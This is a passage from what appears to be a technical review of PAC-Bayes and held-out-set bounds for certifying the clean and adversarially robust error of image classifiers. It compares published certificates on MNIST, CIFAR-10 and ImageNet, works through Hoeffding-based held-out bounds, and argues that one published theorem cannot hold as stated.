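The held-out bound is lower in every row. Using more data for the prior lowers both bounds, because the improvement in the prior outweighs the effect of having fewer images left to compute the bound. In the same comparison, the PAC-Bayes bound was lower on only one of five smaller datasets, at 0.223 against 0.229 for the held-out bound.

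*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) describes a certificate for votes that avoids setting data aside. The analyst splits the data in two, trains a set of classifiers and a prior on each part, and measures each set's error on the other part. The theorem then bounds the average risk of any weighted mixture of the two sets. All the data contribute to training, but each classifier learns from only one part.

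Splitting the data to train a prior may do more harm in the robust case, since Schmidt and colleagues found that robust accuracy keeps improving with more data after clean accuracy has levelled off. But a trained prior may be necessary, since the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier of Mustafa and colleagues was no better than guessing without one.

### Clean certificates without a trained prior

For a given prior and posterior, the robust certificate can't be lower than the clean one, because the complexity term is the same and the robust training error is at least as high. The best clean certificates therefore show how much the bound can rise before it becomes vacuous.

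García-Pérez and colleagues centred the prior on a random starting point and certified a clean error of 0.315 on MNIST. Their best result on CIFAR-10 was 0.738, for a four-layer network with about 10,000 parameters. A four-layer network with 316,000 parameters reached 0.758, and a five-layer network with about 12,000 reached 0.756. For larger networks, the KL term was zero, so the posterior stayed at the prior and nothing was learned from the data. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 has an error of 0.9, so an informative robust certificate obtained this way would probably have to fall between about 0.74 and 0.9.

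Than and Phan report much lower figures for single, unmodified networks on ImageNet. They divide the input space into regions and add to the training error a term that depends on how many images fall into each region. For a vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, their certificate is 0.3.

The theorem behind this certificate can't hold as stated. It covers any bounded loss and any learning method, and with a suitable number of regions its added terms shrink roughly as $n^{-1/4}$. A lookup table that returns the correct label for every training image and a wrong label for everything else has a training error of 0. For inputs with a continuous distribution, its true error is 1, which exceeds the bound when $n$ is large. The 0.3 is therefore not a valid guarantee when the bound is computed on the images that trained the network.

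### A verifier on held-out examples

The simplest rival to a robust PAC-Bayes bound is to set aside 10,000 examples, train on the rest, and run a verifier on the examples set aside. Let $\hat v$ be the share on which the verifier fails. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 95%, the true failure rate is at most

$$\hat v+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\cdot10{,}000}}\approx\hat v+0.012.$$

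Every robust error is also a verifier failure, so this is a valid bound on robust risk. The extra 1.2 points do not depend on the number of weights, the training method or the attack radius. An exact binomial limit adds only about 0.8 points when $\hat v=0.30$. The method works for a single deterministic network. It also works for a Gibbs classifier if the analyst draws a fresh network for each example, which makes the 10,000 results independent.

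The invented classifier at the start of this section has a true robust risk of 36%. If the verifier also raises false alarms on 5% of new images, it fails to verify about 41% of them. The held-out certificate is then about 42%, compared with 46.5% from the training data. False alarms raise both certificates, but the held-out one has no KL term.

A training-data certificate still needs no separate test set, can guide training, and lets the analyst choose the posterior after seeing the data. A held-out set can cover a fixed list of candidates, and with 1,000 networks chosen in advance, the Hoeffding allowance rises only from 1.2 to 2.2 points. But this allowance doesn't cover a network that someone keeps adjusting in response to the held-out results.

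Avoiding a held-out test set matters most when data is scarce, but the KL term also adds more to the bound when the sample is small. With 1,000 labelled examples, holding out 200 adds 8.7 percentage points to the error bound at 95% confidence. A PAC-Bayes bound that uses all 1,000 would match this at 30% error only if its KL term were below about 9, or 0.009 per example. García-Pérez and colleagues' best clean certificate on MNIST had a KL term of about 0.11 per example.
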